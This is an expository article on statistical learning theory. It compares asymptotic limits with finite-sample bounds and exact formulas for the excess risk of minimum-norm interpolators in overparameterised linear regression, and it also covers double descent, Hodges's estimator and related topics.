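# Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees for generalisation in overparameterised models

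## Overparameterised models and the two kinds of guarantee

An overparameterised model is a statistical model with more parameters than training samples. Such a model can usually fit its training data perfectly, including random measurement errors. Neural networks can do this and still predict well on new data, which makes the textbooks' long-standing warning against a perfect fit look too strong. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and only 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With data augmentation and the penalty on large weights switched off, the network correctly labelled every training picture and 85.75 per cent of new pictures, where guessing would get 10 per cent.

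Theorems about overparameterised models give two kinds of guarantee. An asymptotic guarantee describes the limit of a sequence of ever larger problems, as the number of samples n, and often the number of parameters p, goes to infinity. A finite-sample (or non-asymptotic) guarantee holds at a given n and p with a stated probability. The difference matters in practice because anyone with an actual dataset has one n and one p.

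### A thousand samples, five thousand coefficients

Suppose we fit a linear regression with n = 1,000 samples and p = 5,000 coefficients. Sample i consists of a vector x_i of 5,000 features and a response y_i = x_iᵀβ + ε_i, where β is the unknown true coefficient vector and ε_i is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The matrix X has the feature vectors as its rows, and the vector y contains the responses. A fitted model is a coefficient vector b that predicts xᵀb at x.

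Fitting every training point exactly means solving Xb = y, which is 1,000 equations in 5,000 unknowns. If no rows of X are redundant, the solutions form a flat space of p − n = 4,000 dimensions, so there are infinitely many exact fits. Many of them predict badly at new points, because adding a large vector v with Xv = 0 to any exact fit leaves the training predictions unchanged but can change the other predictions by any amount. An exact fit alone therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions at new points.

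Nothing, until someone says which exact fit and which error. The training error of b is its average squared miss on the sample, (1/n)‖y − Xb‖². The test error, or risk, is the expected squared miss on a new pair (x₀, y₀) from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Even the true β misses by the noise, so the quantity of interest is the excess risk, the part of the test error that remains after subtracting the unavoidable part:

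R(b) = E[(y₀ − x₀ᵀb)²] − σ² = (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, measure excess risk against the best prediction rule of any kind, linear or not. Under the linear model here the best rule is xᵀβ, so the two definitions agree. Interpolation means fitting every training point exactly, noise included. The size at which a model first becomes able to do this is the interpolation threshold, p = n in linear regression.

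As for which fit, the standard choice comes from ridge regression, which minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖². The penalty λ > 0 charges for long coefficient vectors. Setting the gradient to zero gives a closed formula:

β̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The matrix in the first version is invertible when λ is positive, so ridge regression has exactly one solution even with p far above n. The second version is algebraically equal to the first and stays well defined as λ shrinks to zero, where it becomes β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This is the minimum-norm interpolator, or ridgeless estimator, which has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the exact fits.

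Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that ordinary training finds the same vector if gradient descent on the squared error starts at b = 0 and uses a small enough step. Each step adds a combination of the rows of X, so the iterates stay in the 1,000-dimensional space that those rows span, which contains only one exact fit.

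The estimate lies in a 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 5,000-dimensional space, so it misses any part of β outside that subspace. Bias is the part of the excess risk due to this missing signal. Variance is the part due to fitted noise, since the estimate reproduces every ε_i at the training points and this distorts its predictions elsewhere. In the simplest model, where the features are independent with equal variance, bias rises as p grows past the threshold because 1,000 rows span a smaller share of the space. Variance falls because the fit can spread the same noise over more coefficients and keep each of them small.

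For a fixed sample, test error plotted against the number of parameters often follows a double descent curve. The error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) gave the curve its name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one demonstration, they used 10,000 handwritten digits and a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer. With 10,000 random features the fitted model had no predictive ability, but with many more it beat the best small model. They attribute this to larger classes containing exact fits of smaller norm, which are smoother functions. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the shape to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues. Sometimes the error instead falls throughout or has several peaks, and in linear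 regression a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peak.

### Four forms of guarantee

In the 1,000 by 5,000 problem, suppose that the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise is also normal. Let r² = ‖β‖². Always predicting zero, whatever the data, gives an excess risk of exactly r², which is a useful baseline. The following four statements all describe the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator.

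A limit. Hastie and colleagues proved that, if n and p grow together with p/n tending to a constant γ > 1 (the proportional regime),

R(β̂) → r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

with R averaged over the training noise. At γ = 5 the right-hand side is 0.8r² + 0.25σ². The theorem does not need normal features, only independent ones with equal variance and slightly more than four finite moments. Strictly speaking, though, it has no consequence for n = 1,000. The statistician Lucien Le Cam called limit theorems "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes him and adds an example: an estimator that equals 42 until the sample reaches ten billion, and the standard estimator from then on, has the same limit as the standard one.

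A rate with an unspecified constant. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, bound the excess risk for any covariance matrix, in terms of effective ranks (counts of how many directions the small eigenvalues are in effect spread over). When all the eigenvalues equal 1, their theorem reduces to

If p ≥ bn, then with probability at least 1 − δ, R(β̂) ≤ c · [ r² · p/n + σ² · log(1/δ) · n/p ].

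The constants b and c are above 1 and depend only on how heavy the tails of the features are. The paper does not give their values, so the theorem does not yield a figure for a particular dataset. It is a finite-sample theorem because it holds at each n that is large enough relative to log(1/δ), and it shows how the noise term shrinks as p/n grows. In the running example, the bound is uninformative whatever the value of c, because the signal term 5cr² exceeds the baseline r². If b exceeds 5, the upper bound does not apply. The theorem is informative for spectra with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, and equal eigenvalues are close to its worst case.

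A finite-sample bound with explicit constants. For normal data, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(β̂) ≤ A·r² + B·σ², where

A = 1 − (1 − √(12 ln(8/δ)/n)) · n/p,

B = (1 + κ√(48 ln(256/δ)/n)) · n/(p − n + 1) · 1/(1 − √(24 ln(8n/δ)/(p − n + 1))),

κ = (1 + √(n/p) + √(2 ln(8/δ)/p)) / (1 − √(n/p) − √(2 ln(8/δ)/p)),

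as long as all the denominators are positive. It is ugly, but every symbol has a known value. For n = 1,000, p = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 0.85r² + 0.98σ².

An exact value. The same paper gives the average over all training samples, with no limit and no slack, for any p ≥ n + 2:

E[R(β̂)] = r²(1 − n/p) + σ² · n/(p − n − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu state the formula for the test error, and subtracting σ² gives the version here. In the example it gives 0.8r² + 0.25σ², which matches the limit to two decimal places. The formula assumes normal features and gives an average, so the error for a particular sample can be higher.

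By the exact formula, the interpolator beats predicting zero on average whenever σ² is below about 0.8r². The explicit bound can be used to prove this only when σ² is below about 0.15r². Nearly all of the difference comes from the proof being loose, because at this size the variance part of the excess risk changes by only about 6 per cent from one sample to the next, far too little to explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.98.

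The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the training set. If we repeatedly drew fresh sets of 1,000 samples and fitted the model to each, then with δ = 0.05 the bound would hold for at least 95 per cent of those sets. It places no limit on the excess risk for the rest, and nobody can tell from the training data whether their set is one of them. Higher confidence usually increases the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm. Moving from one failure in 20 to one in 1,000 raises the explicit bound from 0.85r² + 0.98σ² to about 0.87r² + 1.22σ².

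An average gives much less information about a single draw. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5 per cent of the time, so the exact average guarantees only a bound of 16r² + 5σ² with 95 per cent probability. The explicit bound therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for a single sample, even though it looks looser.

### Why a count of parameters is no help

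Classical learning theory obtains finite-sample guarantees in a different way, assuming little more than that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Take classification, where a wrong label costs 1 and a right one 0. If someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data, its training error is an average of 1,000 independent draws, and with 95 per cent probability its test error is at most 0.039 higher. A fitted model escapes this argument, because the data chose it. A uniform convergence bound repairs the argument by bounding the generalisation gap for every model in a class at once, so that it covers whichever one the training procedure picks. The price depends on the richness of the class, classically its VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The version in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* is

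test error − training error ≤ √((V ln n + ln(1/δ))/n),

and for linear classifiers V is simply p. With p = 5,000 and n = 1,000 the right-hand side is about 5.9, that is, an error rate of at most 590 per cent. Such a bound is vacuous: true, but it excludes nothing. Better constants would not rescue it. A class with more coefficients than samples can match any labels whatever, coin flips included, so it contains models with a perfect training record and hopeless predictions, and no bound that covers them all can be small.

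Networks do no better by this measure. The VC dimension of networks with piecewise-linear units grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports that bounds for modern architectures are usually vacuous. Researchers showed the problem directly on CIFAR-10 by replacing the training labels with random ones. The same kind of network still reached zero training loss, with a test error of 90 per cent.

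The richness of a model class need not be measured by its number of parameters, however. If one limits the length of the coefficient vector, the VC dimension of linear classifiers depends on that length and the size of the data vectors rather than on p. It is disputed whether such refinements can go far enough. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where uniform convergence bounds stay vacuous even for the small set of models that gradient descent actually produces.

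### Where the evidence comes from

Limit theorems give the sharpest general formulas. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), rigorous analysis now covers the double descent curve in linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but there is still no complete theory. Exact calculations avoid taking a limit but require special distributions, and researchers are still working out new cases. For example, *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives both a finite-size and a limiting formula for the same regression model on noisy data. Finite-sample theorems require less exact knowledge of the distribution, but they introduce constants, which may be known or unknown.

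Simulations can check a limit formula at the size of interest, and Geyer considers them the only practical way to do so. Because they draw their data from the assumed model, experiments on real datasets are needed to test whether that model suits real data. The remaining kind of evidence is a guarantee computed for a trained network. Researchers calculate an upper bound on the test error of one network with its final weights, which they can compare with its error on fresh data.

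## What limit theorems show and what they leave open

In the example with 1,000 samples and 5,000 coefficients, the limiting excess risk matched the exact average to two decimal places. The limit theorem did not guarantee this agreement, though its derivation helps explain it. In some well-understood cases, similar theorems are misleading at any realistic sample size.

### Where the limiting risk comes from

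The theorem by Hastie and colleagues also covers models below the interpolation threshold, where the minimum-norm fit is ordinary least squares. With independent features of equal variance and a fixed r², the excess risk tends to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, least squares has no bias, so all of the excess risk comes from noise. For a given X, that risk equals σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. If the sample varied in every direction exactly as much as the population does, all p eigenvalues would equal n and the sum would be p/n. But a random sample varies too much in some directions and too little in others. In the limit, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², and the small ones contribute most to the sum of reciprocals. Their average reciprocal is therefore 1/(1 − γ) instead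 of 1. With half as many parameters as samples, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.9, and the excess risk is twice σ²p/n. As γ approaches 1, the lower end of the interval approaches zero, which produces the peak in the double descent curve.

Above the threshold, the variance term comes from the same calculation with samples and parameters swapped, so the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ replaces XᵀX. Its eigenvalues lie around p, and the average of p divided by an eigenvalue is 1/(1 − 1/γ). Multiplying this average by σ²n/p gives σ²/(γ − 1).

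The bias term is the squared length of the part of β that lies outside the span of the rows of X, which the minimum-norm fit cannot recover. Rotating normal features of equal variance does not change their distribution, so the rows span an n-dimensional subspace that points in a completely random direction. On average, such a subspace captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector, which leaves a bias of r²(1 − 1/γ).

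The formula implies that, at every γ above 1, the interpolator does worse than always predicting zero if r² is no larger than σ². If r² is larger, the interpolator beats zero only once γ exceeds r²/(r² − σ²), and it does best at γ = r/(r − σ). With r² = 5σ², for example, the best γ above 1 is about 1.8, where the excess risk is 3.5σ², compared with 5σ² for predicting zero. A model with half as many parameters as samples would have an excess risk of only σ² if it contained all the relevant features.

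### One dataset, several limits

The proportional regime is one of several limits that statisticians use. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, contrast it with the classical limit, in which p stays fixed while n grows, and with a sparse regime, in which p far exceeds n but few coefficients are nonzero. They instead work with infinitely many features whose joint distribution does not change with n. This is possible as long as the eigenvalues s_1, s_2, ... have a finite sum, so they cannot all be equal.

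These limits differ for the same 1,000 samples and 5,000 coefficients. The table shows what the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit tends to under four readings of those numbers. In the first three, the features are independent normal variables with equal variance. The last uses normal features with an illustrative spectrum and Cheng and Montanari's formulas.

| What stays the same as n grows | Limit of the excess risk |
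|---|---|
| The number of parameters, p = 5,000 | 0 |
| The ratio p/n = 5 | 0.8r² + 0.25σ² |
| The exponent in p = n^1.23 | r² |
| An infinite list of features with s_j = 1/j² | σ² |

For features with equal variance, the exact average shows that the fixed ratio is the right choice. We could not have determined this from the numbers 1,000 and 5,000 alone, because all four sequences are legitimate and all four theorems are true. The bottom row also depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, which the counts do not tell us. If s_j falls as 1/j^α with α above 1, the formulas give a limit of (α − 1)σ².

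Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on a fixed, possibly infinite set of nonlinear features of an input with d coordinates. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, distinguish two approaches to studying it. One fixes the model and finds the rate n^(−α) at which the test error falls as the sample size n grows. The other lets n grow as a power of d and finds the limiting test error. Misiakiewicz and Saeed expect the results of both to be accurate only for large samples or dimensions.

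Limits that hold the input dimension d fixed and limits that let d grow with the sample size n can lead to different conclusions about what a model learns. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs with 50 coordinates each, and the target function has a linear part and a quadratic part. If d stays at 50 and the kernel and penalty are suitable, the error on both parts goes to zero as n grows. But 1,000 is also about 50^1.77, so the same sample can be studied through a limit in which d grows and n grows as d^1.77. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. It proves that when the exponent is strictly between 1 and 2, kernel ridge regression learns the linear part and none of the quadratic part in this limit. This is plausible because a quadratic function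 of 50 coordinates has 1,275 second-degree coefficients, more than there are samples.

### A limit for redundant models

A further complication is that many settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same predictions. The classical theory for fixed p assumes that each prediction rule corresponds to a single parameter vector. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), drops that assumption but still keeps the model fixed as n goes to infinity.

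The central quantity is the learning coefficient ℓ. Let K(w) be the extra log-loss of the parameter vector w relative to the true distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the volume of parameters with K(w) below ε shrinks like ε^ℓ as ε goes to zero. In a model without redundancy, this region is a p-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε, so ℓ = p/2. Watanabe proved that, under his conditions, the expected excess log-loss of Bayesian prediction is about ℓ/n. For regression with normal noise, this corresponds to an excess risk of 2σ²ℓ/n, which equals σ²p/n in a model without redundancy.

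Suppose a model predicts abx from x, with two parameters a and b, and the true slope is zero. K is proportional to (ab)², so it is zero along both axes, not just at one point. The region where |ab| is below √ε has an area of order √ε·log(1/ε), far larger than the area of order ε that two ordinary parameters would give. So ℓ = 1/2, the same as for an ordinary model with one parameter.

This result shows how a large network could behave like a small model, and it gives a precise measure of how small. But it still relies on a limit in which the network stays the same size while the number of samples n goes to infinity. The networks people train often have many more weights than samples. The result also concerns averages over a Bayesian posterior, while ordinary training returns a single set of weights.

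### Why a limit may not describe the sample at hand

The limit of a sequence does not constrain any finite number of its terms. Le Cam's remark that limit theorems have no content for a particular n appears above. In a passage that Geyer quotes, he adds that they can only "suggest certain approaches", whose performance someone must then check on the actual case. Le Cam would have preferred approximations with error bounds, but he let n tend to infinity because the bounds he could derive were often too crude to use.

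In the introduction to his textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, van der Vaart (2012) gives an example of why a limit alone does not show how accurate an approximation is. A statistician approximates a number by treating it as the 25th term of some sequence and using the sequence's limit instead. The accuracy of this approximation depends entirely on the choice of sequence, since any number can be the 25th term of a sequence with any limit.

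Cheng and Montanari ask whether a statistician with the single pair (n, d) = (1000, 50) should treat d as a constant, as a fixed fraction of n, or as growing like n^(2/3). In least squares with normal features, where d is the number of parameters p, the choice makes little difference. The classical limit gives an excess risk of 0.0500σ² and the proportional limit gives 0.0526σ², while the exact average is 0.0527σ². With 500 parameters, the choice matters much more. The classical formula σ²p/n gives 0.5σ², while the proportional formula gives σ², which is within a quarter of a per cent of the exact average.

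A statistician can plug the observed p/n into the proportional formula even if p/n never converges. If p/n varies between 2 and 10 forever, the proportional theorem applies along any subsequence where the ratio converges, with the limit as γ. The gap between the true excess risk and the formula, evaluated at the actual p/n, therefore shrinks to zero along the whole sequence. The argument needs the ratio to stay away from 1. It fails along p = n + 2, for instance, where the formula gives half the exact average variance. It also doesn't show how small the gap is at n = 1,000. Cheng and Montanari go further and argue that the division into regimes reflects the tools of the proofs more than any real difference between the statistical problems.

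Another objection is that the proportional regime does not match what statisticians usually mean by more data. A study with 1,000 samples and 5,000 features still has the same 5,000 features after collecting another 1,000 samples. In the proportional limit, 2,000 samples come with 10,000 coefficients, so the data distribution changes, and the average squared coefficient halves to keep r² constant. The limit at γ = 5 therefore does not describe what happens as the study collects more data. Doubling its sample size moves it along the risk curve to γ = 2.5, where the excess risk is 0.6r² + 0.67σ² instead of 0.8r² + 0.25σ². The additional data therefore make the interpolator worse when r² is less than about 2.1σ².

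The order of limits also matters. For the minimum-norm fit with equal-variance normal features, the excess risk tends to zero as n goes to infinity at fixed p, and remains zero if p then goes to infinity. If p goes to infinity first, the excess risk tends to r² for every n, so letting n go to infinity afterwards does not change it. In a model where the features are noisy views of a few hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that the risk can keep falling as γ → ∞, and they specify that this limit is taken after n and p have gone to infinity.

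The ridge penalty causes a similar problem. For a fixed λ > 0 the variance is at most σ²·tr(Σ)/(4λn), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it vanishes as n grows, however small λ is. Setting λ to zero before letting n grow can give a different result. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if s_j falls like j^(−1−a) and the features are independent, the variance of the interpolator stays of order σ² at every sample size. In the paper's experiments with points on a disc, the variance levelled off for the Laplacian kernel but grew without bound for the neural tangent kernel, which describes a certain kind of very wide network.

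Their analysis also covers the intermediate case where λ shrinks as n^(−b). The variance is then of order σ²n^(b/(1+a) − 1) until b reaches 1 + a, when the penalty is about as small as the nth eigenvalue, s_n, and stops helping. So whether a penalty of one millionth is effectively zero depends on its size relative to s_n. Limits where λ is either fixed or exactly zero leave out this comparison.

Even when the right limit is clear, a limit theorem can be too coarse. The proportional theorems usually give the excess risk up to an additive error that goes to zero. If the excess risk itself goes to zero, as in benign overfitting, such a theorem does not show how fast. Cheng and Montanari give this as a reason to prove approximations with a small relative error instead.

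### Pointwise and uniform convergence

In 1951 the statistician Joseph Hodges found an estimator that looks unbeatable as the sample size tends to infinity but performs poorly at every finite sample size. It estimates the unknown mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n independent observations. The obvious estimate is the sample average. Hodges's estimator also uses the sample average, but when the average lies within n^(−1/4) of zero, it multiplies the average by a constant c between −1 and 1, here one half.

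If θ is not zero, the average eventually leaves the shrinking window around zero, and the two estimates coincide. If θ is zero, the average almost always falls inside the window, because it fluctuates only on the scale n^(−1/2), and Hodges's estimate halves it. So in the limit Hodges's estimate is as accurate as the average for every θ except zero, where halving cuts the squared error to a quarter.

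Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, computed the mean squared error exactly, as a multiple of the 1/n that the sample average achieves. At n = 100 the multiple peaks at 2.5, for true means θ near 0.32. At n = 1,000 it peaks at 6.0, for θ near 0.16. The same calculation for a million observations gives a peak above 200. As n grows, the region of high error moves towards zero, so any fixed θ other than zero eventually falls outside it, but the peak multiple keeps increasing.

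Convergence is pointwise if for each θ there is a sample size beyond which the limit is a good approximation, and uniform if the same sample size works for every θ. Anyone who needs to estimate θ has a fixed n and does not know θ, so only uniform convergence helps them.

Vos argues that variance is the wrong measure, because near zero Hodges's estimate responds to a change in θ only half as strongly as the average does. Judged by Fisher information, which takes that response into account, the estimate loses its apparent advantage over the average at zero, and at n = 1,000 its efficiency falls to 66 per cent in its worst region. Prediction is usually judged by squared error, though, and by that measure the example still holds.

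Hodges's estimate is artificial, but methods that choose which coefficients to set to zero share its weakness. Some of them have the oracle property, meaning that in the limit they perform as well as if the true zeros were known in advance. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, proved that if an estimator finds the true zeros with probability tending to 1, its worst-case scaled risk tends to the largest value the loss function can take, which is infinity for squared error.

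Suppose that a coefficient equals h/√n for some fixed nonzero h. Samples of size n are then so similar to samples from the zero case that no test can separate the two with certainty, however large n is. An estimator that sets a true zero to zero with probability tending to 1 must therefore also set this coefficient to zero with probability tending to 1. Its error is then h/√n, and n times the squared error is h². Since h can be arbitrarily large, no bound on n times the squared error holds for all coefficients at once.

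Leeb and Pötscher also ran simulations with a popular method of this type, the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty. When they tuned it to identify zero coefficients, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood got worse as the sample grew. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) extends this finding by showing that, for procedures built on Hodges's estimate, the erratic behaviour is not confined to the neighbourhood of a single point. These results are consistent with the oracle property, which is a pointwise statement, but they make it a poor guide to the error on a dataset with some small coefficients.

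### An older version of the problem

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the theory of induction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach tried to justify estimating a long-run frequency by the observed frequency. After m heads in n tosses, the rule is to guess m/n and to revise the guess as tosses accumulate. He conceded that nobody can prove that the long-run frequency exists, but argued that if it does, the rule will come within any chosen margin of it after finitely many tosses and stay there. If it doesn't exist, no rule can find it. He concluded that a gambler who has to bet has good reason to follow this rule.

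Infinitely many rules besides m/n have the same guarantee. For example, the guess m/n + 1,000/n, capped at 1, also converges to the long-run frequency. For any data seen so far and any guess, some convergent rule makes that guess now. Geyer's estimator, which equals 42 for the first ten billion samples, illustrates the same problem. Reichenbach knew of the objection and appealed to simplicity to justify preferring m/n. His former student Wesley Salmon did not think simplicity was enough and looked for further conditions that would single out the rule. Modern statistics mostly compares the rules' errors at finite n instead. That comparison requires an assumption about how the data arise, such as independent tosses, which Reichenbach had been trying to avoid.

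John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) is about a different confusion, between a limit of properties and a property of a limiting object. In his terms, an approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the first. Taking a quantity to infinity does not always produce an idealisation. If an ellipsoid is stretched lengthwise without end while its waist keeps a radius of 1, its ratio of surface area to volume tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Because a long ellipsoid's ratio is close to 3π/4, that limit is a good approximation and the infinite cylinder is a bad model.

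This distinction separates two kinds of limit used for regression. The proportional limit is the limit of a sequence of excess risks, one for each n. It doesn't describe an infinite regression problem with, say, five times as many coefficients as samples, because the ratio of two infinite numbers is undefined. It can only approximate the excess risk at finite n, so the question is how large the error is. A problem with infinitely many features and a fixed distribution, by contrast, is well defined at n = 1,000. One can prove theorems about it at that sample size, and then ask separately whether it resembles the data.

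### What limits are good for

Limits are still the main tool of statistical theory. Klaassen, who thinks mathematical statistics should focus on finite samples, says limits dominate because finite-sample problems are difficult. A stronger defence, from University of Warwick lecture notes, is that asymptotic analysis can reveal which aspects of a complex problem matter most. Reid (2003), in *Asymptotics and the theory of inference*, likewise says that it suggests what information the data contain and how to extract it.

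A regression with 5,000 coefficients has 5,000 unknown numbers in β, a noise distribution and a feature distribution, but the proportional formula for the limiting excess risk depends only on γ, r² and σ². The direction of β doesn't matter, and neither does the shape of the feature distribution once its variance is fixed and its tails are not too heavy. This would be hard to discover from a table of simulated errors without already knowing which quantities to plot. Hastie and colleagues found the same limit for certain features computed by a random one-layer network, which are far from independent, and compared the curves with simulations at n = 200.

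Approximations from limit theorems are also often accurate at modest sample sizes. Van der Vaart's example is the t-test, which checks a hypothesis about a mean by dividing the sample average by its estimated standard error. For large samples, the test can use critical values from the normal distribution whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the variance is finite. When the data are normal, the exact error rate is known, and a test that uses these values to reject a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time does so 12 per cent of the time with five observations and 6.5 per cent with twenty. Geyer, the sceptic, has a similar case from statistical genetics, where all the measurements on related animals depend on one another and there is no natural sense in which the sample size grows. The standard approximation needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals, but the correction made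 no difference with 2,000.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, shows most clearly how much depends on the choice of limit. It takes the log-odds of a yes to be xᵀβ and estimates β by maximum likelihood. The textbook theory holds the number of coefficients p fixed and lets the number of observations n grow. In that limit the estimate centres on the true β with a known standard deviation, and a common rule of thumb is that this approximation is safe with five to ten observations per coefficient. Sur and Candès (2019), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, analysed the case where n and p grow in proportion.

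One of their logistic regression examples has n = 4,000 and p = 800. The features are independent normal variables with variance 1/4,000. A hundred coefficients equal 10, a hundred equal −10, and the rest are zero. Classical theory predicts that the estimate of a coefficient centres on the true value with a standard deviation of about 2.7. In the proportional limit, it centres on 1.5 times the true value with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so coefficients of 10 tend to be estimated near 15. For a person whose true log-odds are 2 (a probability of 88 per cent), the fitted log-odds centre on 3 (95 per cent). The usual likelihood-ratio statistic is also about 1.5 times too large, so a test at the 5 per cent level finds about 11 per cent of the irrelevant features significant.

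Simulations with n = 4,000 and p = 800 agreed with the proportional theory and not with the classical one. The model has fewer parameters than samples, so interpolation does not explain the classical theory's failure, and 4,000 is not a small sample. The classical theorem is true, but it applies when n is large compared with p, and 800 coefficients are too many for 4,000 samples. The proportional formulas depend on the variance of xᵀβ, which an analyst does not know, but Sur and Candès propose a way to estimate it from the data. Their theorem is also a limit, so its accuracy at n = 4,000 has to be checked by simulation, as Le Cam said of limit theorems in general.

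## Exact formulas at finite sample size

The exact average quoted earlier for independent normal features is one of the two cases of a formula that covers almost every n and p. *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983) covered models with fewer parameters than samples. Belkin and colleagues' paper on weak features extended the formula past the interpolation threshold.

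Both analyses allow the model to leave out relevant features. Suppose the response is a linear function of many independent standard normal features plus normal noise, and the model uses p of them. Let r² be the squared length of the coefficients on the features in the model, and u² the squared length of the coefficients on those left out. The average test error of the minimum-norm fit equals

(u² + σ²) · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2,

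r²(1 − n/p) + (u² + σ²) · (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. The omitted features are independent of the included ones, so their contribution behaves like extra noise, and u² and σ² enter only as a sum. If the model includes every relevant feature, u² is zero, and subtracting σ² leaves an excess risk of σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and the familiar r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it.

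### Where the two factors come from

Take p above n and no omitted features. Substituting y = Xβ + ε into β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives

β − β̂ = (I − Π)β − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix Π projects onto the space that the rows of X span. The first vector is perpendicular to that space and the second lies inside it, so their squared lengths add:

‖β − β̂‖² = ‖(I − Π)β‖² + εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

Since the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the left-hand side is the excess risk. The first term on the right is the bias, which averages r²(1 − n/p) because the randomly oriented row space captures a fraction n/p of r² on average, as in the derivation of the limit.

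Averaging the second term over the noise gives σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products of n normal vectors and is called a Wishart matrix. The ith diagonal entry of its inverse equals 1/D², where D is the distance from the ith row of X to the span of the other n − 1 rows. The space orthogonal to that span has k = p − n + 1 dimensions, and the ith row is normal and independent of the other rows. So D² is a sum of k squared standard normal variables, which is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom.

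The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3. Here k = p − n + 1, so the mean is 1/(p − n − 1). The trace is the sum of n such reciprocals, so its mean is n/(p − n − 1). When k is 1 or 2, the distance D is close to zero so often that the mean of 1/D² is infinite, which explains the infinite values at p = n and p = n + 1. Below the threshold, the same argument applies to XᵀX, with n and p swapped.

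The same facts give the full distribution of the variance part. Rotating the n samples so that ε points along the first axis does not change the distribution of XXᵀ. The variance part is therefore distributed as ‖ε‖² times a diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, or σ² times the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables with n and p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. This is a scaled F distribution.

### Exact average, limit and typical dataset

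With γ = p/n, the limiting variance σ²/(γ − 1) equals σ²n/(p − n). The exact average has p − n − 1 in the denominator instead, and the bias terms are identical. For n = 40, the table gives the variance part as a multiple of σ², along with its median over datasets, calculated from the F distribution.

| p | Exact average, n/(p − n − 1) | Limiting formula, n/(p − n) | Median over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
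| 80 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 4.44 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 42 | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| 41 | infinite | 40 | 28 |

The exact average is 1 + 1/(p − n − 1) times the limiting value, and this factor depends only on the gap p − n. At p = n + 2 the factor is 2 for any sample size. The two values agree within 1 per cent only when p exceeds n by at least 101. This is consistent with the limit theorem, which holds p/n fixed, so the gap grows with n. At p/n = 1.05, the gap is 2 with 40 samples and 50 with 1,000, where the two formulas differ by about 2 per cent. The convergence is therefore not uniform near p/n = 1.

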